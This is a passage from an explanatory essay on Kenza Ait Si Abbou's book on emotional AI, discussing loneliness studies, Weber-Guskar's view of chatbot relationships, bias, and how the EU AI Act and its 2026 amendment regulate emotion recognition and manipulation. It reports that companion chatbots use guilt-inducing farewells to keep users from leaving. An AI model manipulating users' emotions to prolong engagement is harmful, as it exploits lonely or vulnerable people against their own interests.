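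This result can't establish that chatbots make people lonely, because the researchers randomised the kind of chat but let participants decide how much to use it beyond a daily minimum. Lonely people may instead choose to talk to a chatbot more. The effect could also run both ways, if a lonely person turns to the chatbot in the evening and then has less reason to ring anyone. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to assign the amount of use as well, and ideally give some participants no chatbot. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so an app that plays a devoted girlfriend could have quite different effects.

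AI companions also have benefits, which deserve the same scrutiny. De Freitas and colleagues count relief from loneliness among the social benefits that people increasingly get from them. Szczuka says that such systems can comfort people who feel isolated or overlooked. In *Gefühle der Zukunft* ("Feelings of the future"), the philosopher Eva Weber-Guskar mentions many accounts from users who were steadied by personal conversations with chatbots during the pandemic lockdowns. She also cites a newspaper story about a man who overcame years of depression with Replika after no therapy had worked. These accounts are presumably sincere, but people whom a chatbot didn't help have less reason to talk about it, and depression sometimes lifts for other reasons.

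The effect of a chatbot depends heavily on what it replaces. Someone on a waiting list for therapy might otherwise spend the evening alone, and the chatbot may well be the better choice. A teenager with friends nearby might use it instead of seeing them, so an average over the two cases would not describe either. "Too early to say" was a sensible answer in 2023 and is still a fair one about long-term effects, but hardly about chatbots manipulating users who try to say goodbye.

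### Weber-Guskar's alternative

Weber-Guskar agrees with Ait Si Abbou that in most applications a machine does not need feelings of its own. It only needs to detect people's feelings and simulate expressions of feeling. But Weber-Guskar defines affective computing more broadly, as aiming to recognise feelings, simulate them and deliberately stimulate them in others. Ait Si Abbou's definition includes the first two aims but omits the third, of which a guilt-inducing goodbye is an example.

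Ait Si Abbou and Weber-Guskar also differ on what a relationship with a chatbot is. For Ait Si Abbou, it is a simulated substitute for friends who are too busy. Weber-Guskar likewise doesn't consider it real friendship or love, and her chapter on relationships uses the phrase "semblance of friendship and love". But the chapter's next heading refers to "new kinds of relationship" and describes them as "not one for everything, but something for many". On this view, a chatbot can be worth having without being a friend, as long as nobody expects it to do everything a friend does.

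"A new kind of relationship" seems to describe the care workers better than "a substitute for friendship", since they aren't replacing a missing friend when they talk to the robot Robbie. Companion chatbots, too, might then be judged as good or bad in their own way, rather than against a good friend, beside whom a substitute will always look poor. Weber-Guskar doesn't assume that the new relationship is harmless, and the chapter ends with the "dangers of fiction" and the challenge of new emotional repertoires.

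Weber-Guskar is less willing than Ait Si Abbou to leave the verdict to future research. Psychology and sociology can supply the data, she argues, but people also have to decide which changes they want, and they should not let a few large companies decide for them. She gives the example of Maja Matarić, a leading researcher on robots that encourage patients through therapy and rehabilitation exercises. Matarić promotes these smiling robots enthusiastically at conferences, but over coffee she called social chatbots very bad for young people who already spend too much time online. Weber-Guskar asks why a machine that cheers up the sick should be unproblematic if one that entertains or calms the healthy is not. One possible answer is that a rehabilitation robot has done its job when the patient can manage without it, whereas a companion app usually has no such endpoint.

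## Her ethical demands, later EU law and the book's reception

According to its publisher, Droemer Knaur, the book is concerned with how people can keep their self-determination when machines recognise and use their feelings. Ait Si Abbou told HTGF that emotions "control everything", including business decisions. If that is even partly true, a company that can read a customer's feelings has a way to influence her decisions. The publisher promises surprising answers but does not say what they are. In interviews and on her website, Ait Si Abbou directs her appeals mostly to the people who build and sell the technology.

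### What she asks of companies

Her clearest demand was that start-ups be aware of how powerful AI is and act responsibly. She made it in the HTGF interview, shortly before a keynote at the fund's Family Day, an event with about 1,000 people. She sees a risk that fierce competition and a strong focus on profit lead companies to use AI carelessly, deploying it too soon and noticing biased algorithms and privacy problems only afterwards.

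This account of how things go wrong is plausible, but a founder would struggle to act on it. Ait Si Abbou also said that start-ups need to focus completely on their business, especially in the beginning. That is when a company decides what data to collect and how long to keep it, and those decisions are hard to reverse. If an investor wanted a mood-reading feature by spring and nobody had tested it on older voices, a founder could use her advice to justify either launching or waiting.

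Start-ups are also not the only companies that matter. In the same interview she said that the tech giants do the basic research and create the technology on which start-ups build specialised products. A small company that rents a language model for its companion app can't easily find out how the model was trained to respond to sad people. Her demand makes more sense if it also applies to the companies that supply the models.

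On her website, *i am kenza*, which dates from her time at Deutsche Telekom, she describes how she came to the subject. She was on stage praising software that takes over repetitive office work when someone in the audience said it could replace them and asked what to do then. She realised that her engineering degree had taught her to build an intelligent machine but not to answer that question. She started a blog of conversations with experts on digital responsibility. One conversation, with Clara Neppel, covers a standard and a certification programme for trustworthy AI from the IEEE, an engineers' association. A certificate is more concrete than an appeal to conscience because an outsider checks the product against a list. But certification is voluntary, and careless companies have the least reason to apply.

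Ait Si Abbou thinks the danger lies in people's intentions, not in the technology. That fits a company that deliberately exploits lonely users, but not her own example of firms that launch too early and discover the bias later, because those firms may mean well and still miss an error nobody has looked for. Carelessness would be a better word for most of what worries her, and it calls for different remedies.

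### Bias and shared responsibility

In a 2021 interview with the online magazine poco.lit., *Everyone shares the responsibility of reducing the unconscious bias in artificial intelligence*, Ait Si Abbou had already described bias without bad intentions. The magazine's publishers were annoyed that translation programs usually turned the English word "scientist" into the masculine *Wissenschaftler*. She explained that the programs don't choose this consciously but learn it from the data available to them, much as people learn insensitive language from their upbringing and surroundings.

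Ait Si Abbou argues that the danger of a prejudice depends on the power of the person who holds it. A prejudiced judge can ruin a defendant's life, while a prejudiced parent at her son's daycare is merely unpleasant. AI has what she calls "a quantitative power", because so many people use it. The same reasoning applies to emotion recognition, since software that classifies a particular accent as aggressive treats callers unfairly on every line, while a call-centre employee with the same prejudice affects only the callers they speak to.

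She wants more diverse development teams and more critical reflection within them. Diverse teams may well notice a problem sooner, though they would still have to measure the software's error rates for different groups of people. She also thinks too much media coverage blames developers alone. Self-learning systems keep learning from their users after release, so society is "just as responsible as the development team", and users should think about the consequences of every like.

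This argument works best for social media feeds, which adapt to people's clicks, and less well for the systems in her 2023 book. A caller can't retrain the hotline that has classed her as angry, and the Parkinson's researchers had finished training their model before they tried it on new patients. Even when a system learns from users, the company decides which behaviour it learns from. If responsibility grows with power, as her comparison of the judge and the parent suggests, the company's share must be much larger than the user's.

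### What EU law requires

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, the year after the book came out. The Act regulates emotion recognition according to where a company or authority uses it, so the same software can be illegal in an office and legal in a shop.

Employers and educational institutions may not use AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as the face, voice or pulse. The ÖAW researchers explain the ban by saying that such systems may discriminate and can become a means of surveillance that undermines the right to strike, join a union or set up a works council. A manager who could see which employees looked angry after a staff meeting could guess who might organise the others.

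The ban has exceptions for medical and safety purposes. The Act also allows systems to detect physical states such as pain or fatigue, for example in a car that warns a drowsy driver. The ÖAW researchers find the boundary between physical states and emotions blurred. An employer may be allowed to detect that a lorry driver is tired but not that he is fed up, although both may show in the same facial expression.

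The Act separately bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposely manipulative or deceptive techniques to substantially distort people's behaviour, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made and suffer, or are likely to suffer, significant harm. Another provision protects people whom a system exploits because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. A company can break these rules without intending harm. On this point the Act is stricter than Ait Si Abbou's remark about intentions, and better suited to the problem she describes.

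Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally legal, but those who use it must tell the people exposed to it, with exceptions for some law enforcement. The Act also lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, so companies must meet a long list of requirements, which include running a risk management system for as long as the product is in use. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine.

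In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable with an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems, but left the existing bans in place. The Slovenian regulator's guide, AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, confirms that the postponement doesn't cover the duty of chatbot providers to inform users. These dates now apply:

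| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions from biometric data at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI system or that one is reading their emotions | 2 August 2026 |
| Duty of providers to mark AI-generated text, sound and images | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
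| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |

### The customer and the employee on the same call

In a complaint call, the rules depend on whose emotions the company analyses. The company may use software that estimates a customer's anger from her voice, because she is not dealing with it as an employee or student. Since August 2026 it has had to tell her that it uses such software, and it must also comply with data protection law. From December 2027 the system must meet the high-risk requirements as well.

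If the same software estimates the employee's anger, the company is breaking the law. The company must ensure that the software analyses only the customer's speech, which is simple if the system records the two voices separately and harder if it records them together.

The ban and the Act's definition of emotion recognition cover only biometric data, so a chatbot that looks for words such as "outrageous" in a customer's typed messages falls outside both. The company must tell the customer that she is writing to a machine, but the Act's duty to disclose emotion recognition doesn't apply. The ÖAW researchers count this exclusion of text among the law's gaps. The gap matters more as language models get better at detecting emotions in text.

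The exception for text also weakens the employee's protection. Her employer may not analyse the irritation in her voice but could analyse the wording of her emails, and perhaps even a transcript of her calls. The employer could also judge her by the customers' emotions. If the software shows that callers usually become angrier while talking to her, her supervisor learns something about her performance without analysing her own feelings. This might be unfair to an employee who gets the most difficult cases, and the ban doesn't clearly prevent it.

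The Act classifies many systems for managing staff as high-risk, which adds obligations from December 2027. But the ÖAW researchers expect years of argument over which data a personnel department may collect and which count as forbidden emotion recognition at work. Courts will probably have to settle these disputes.

### Which of her concerns remain

The AI Act only partly protects self-determination, the publisher's theme. It requires a company to inform the caller about emotion analysis, but not to ask for her consent. She can hang up, but then her invoice doesn't get corrected. A right to complain without emotion analysis, and without being disadvantaged for it, would help her more than a longer announcement.

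Ait Si Abbou's complaint about haste is also still justified. The high-risk duties are the part of the Act that most directly forces companies to look for problems before they sell a system, but the EU has postponed them while such systems are already in use. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, the EU wanted the technical standards and support to be ready before enforcement starts. That is a decent reason for the delay, since a company can hardly prove that it meets an unfinished standard. Until enforcement starts, though, people whose emotions a company analyses depend more on the voluntary responsibility that Ait Si Abbou calls for.

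The amendment may help with bias because it extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Ait Si Abbou names bias and privacy as two problems that companies discover too late, but solving one can make the other worse. To find out whether software rates Black callers as angrier than white callers, a company has to know which callers are Black. Many callers would not want a hotline to store that information. The sensible compromise is a separate test with volunteers, whose data the company deletes afterwards, although volunteers may not sound like callers who are really upset.

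The Act is weakest on the kind of relationship that interests her most, between a machine and someone who confides in it. A companion app may form such a relationship with an adult as long as it discloses that it is a machine and doesn't manipulate the user in a harmful way. Many users become attached even though they know it is a machine. The guilt-inducing farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found would be a hard case, because they are manipulative in the ordinary sense, but keeping someone in a chat for ten more minutes is probably not significant harm. A regulator would have to show that the harm builds up over months.

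People also cannot always use the rights they have. The ÖAW researchers recommend a study of situations in which those affected are too dependent or vulnerable to go to court, such as travellers at a border or workers in insecure jobs. Ait Si Abbou's answer to unequal knowledge is education, and the law has moved partly in that direction. The Act obliged companies to make sure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, written before the amendment was final, describes this duty as already in force. It does not cover the companies' customers, who are the readers she writes for.

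### Prize nomination, interviews and reviews

According to the publisher's blurb on jpc, *Menschenversteher* was nominated for the Deutscher Wirtschaftsbuchpreis 2023, the German Business Book Prize. The business newspaper *Handelsblatt*, the Frankfurt Book Fair and Goldman Sachs founded the prize to promote books that explain business and economics to a wide public. In 2016, volunteers from Goldman Sachs' Frankfurt office read and reviewed the ten shortlisted titles, according to the bank's *Frankfurt Team Participates in Prestigious Book Prize*. The blurb doesn't specify whether *Menschenversteher* reached the shortlist in 2023. "Nominated" could refer to an earlier, larger selection, which would be a much smaller distinction.

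The media coverage consists mainly of conversations with the author. The streaming service Anghami lists ntv's podcast episode of March 2023 as *Ist es gut, wenn Maschinen Gefühle triggern, Kenza Ait Si Abbou?* ("Is it good when machines trigger feelings?"). Triggering feelings is the one aim of affective computing that her definition leaves out. Siemens' podcast followed in April and HTGF's interview in June.

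These interviews are good evidence of what she thinks, but their purpose was to present her book, not to assess it. HTGF was also hosting the event where she was about to speak. It wrote in its headline that emotional AI can read humans "even better than we can", which is a stronger claim than she makes in her answers, and it did not ask her how anyone had measured the difference between AI and humans.

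A search of German newspapers, radio and trade journals turned up no independent review of the book.
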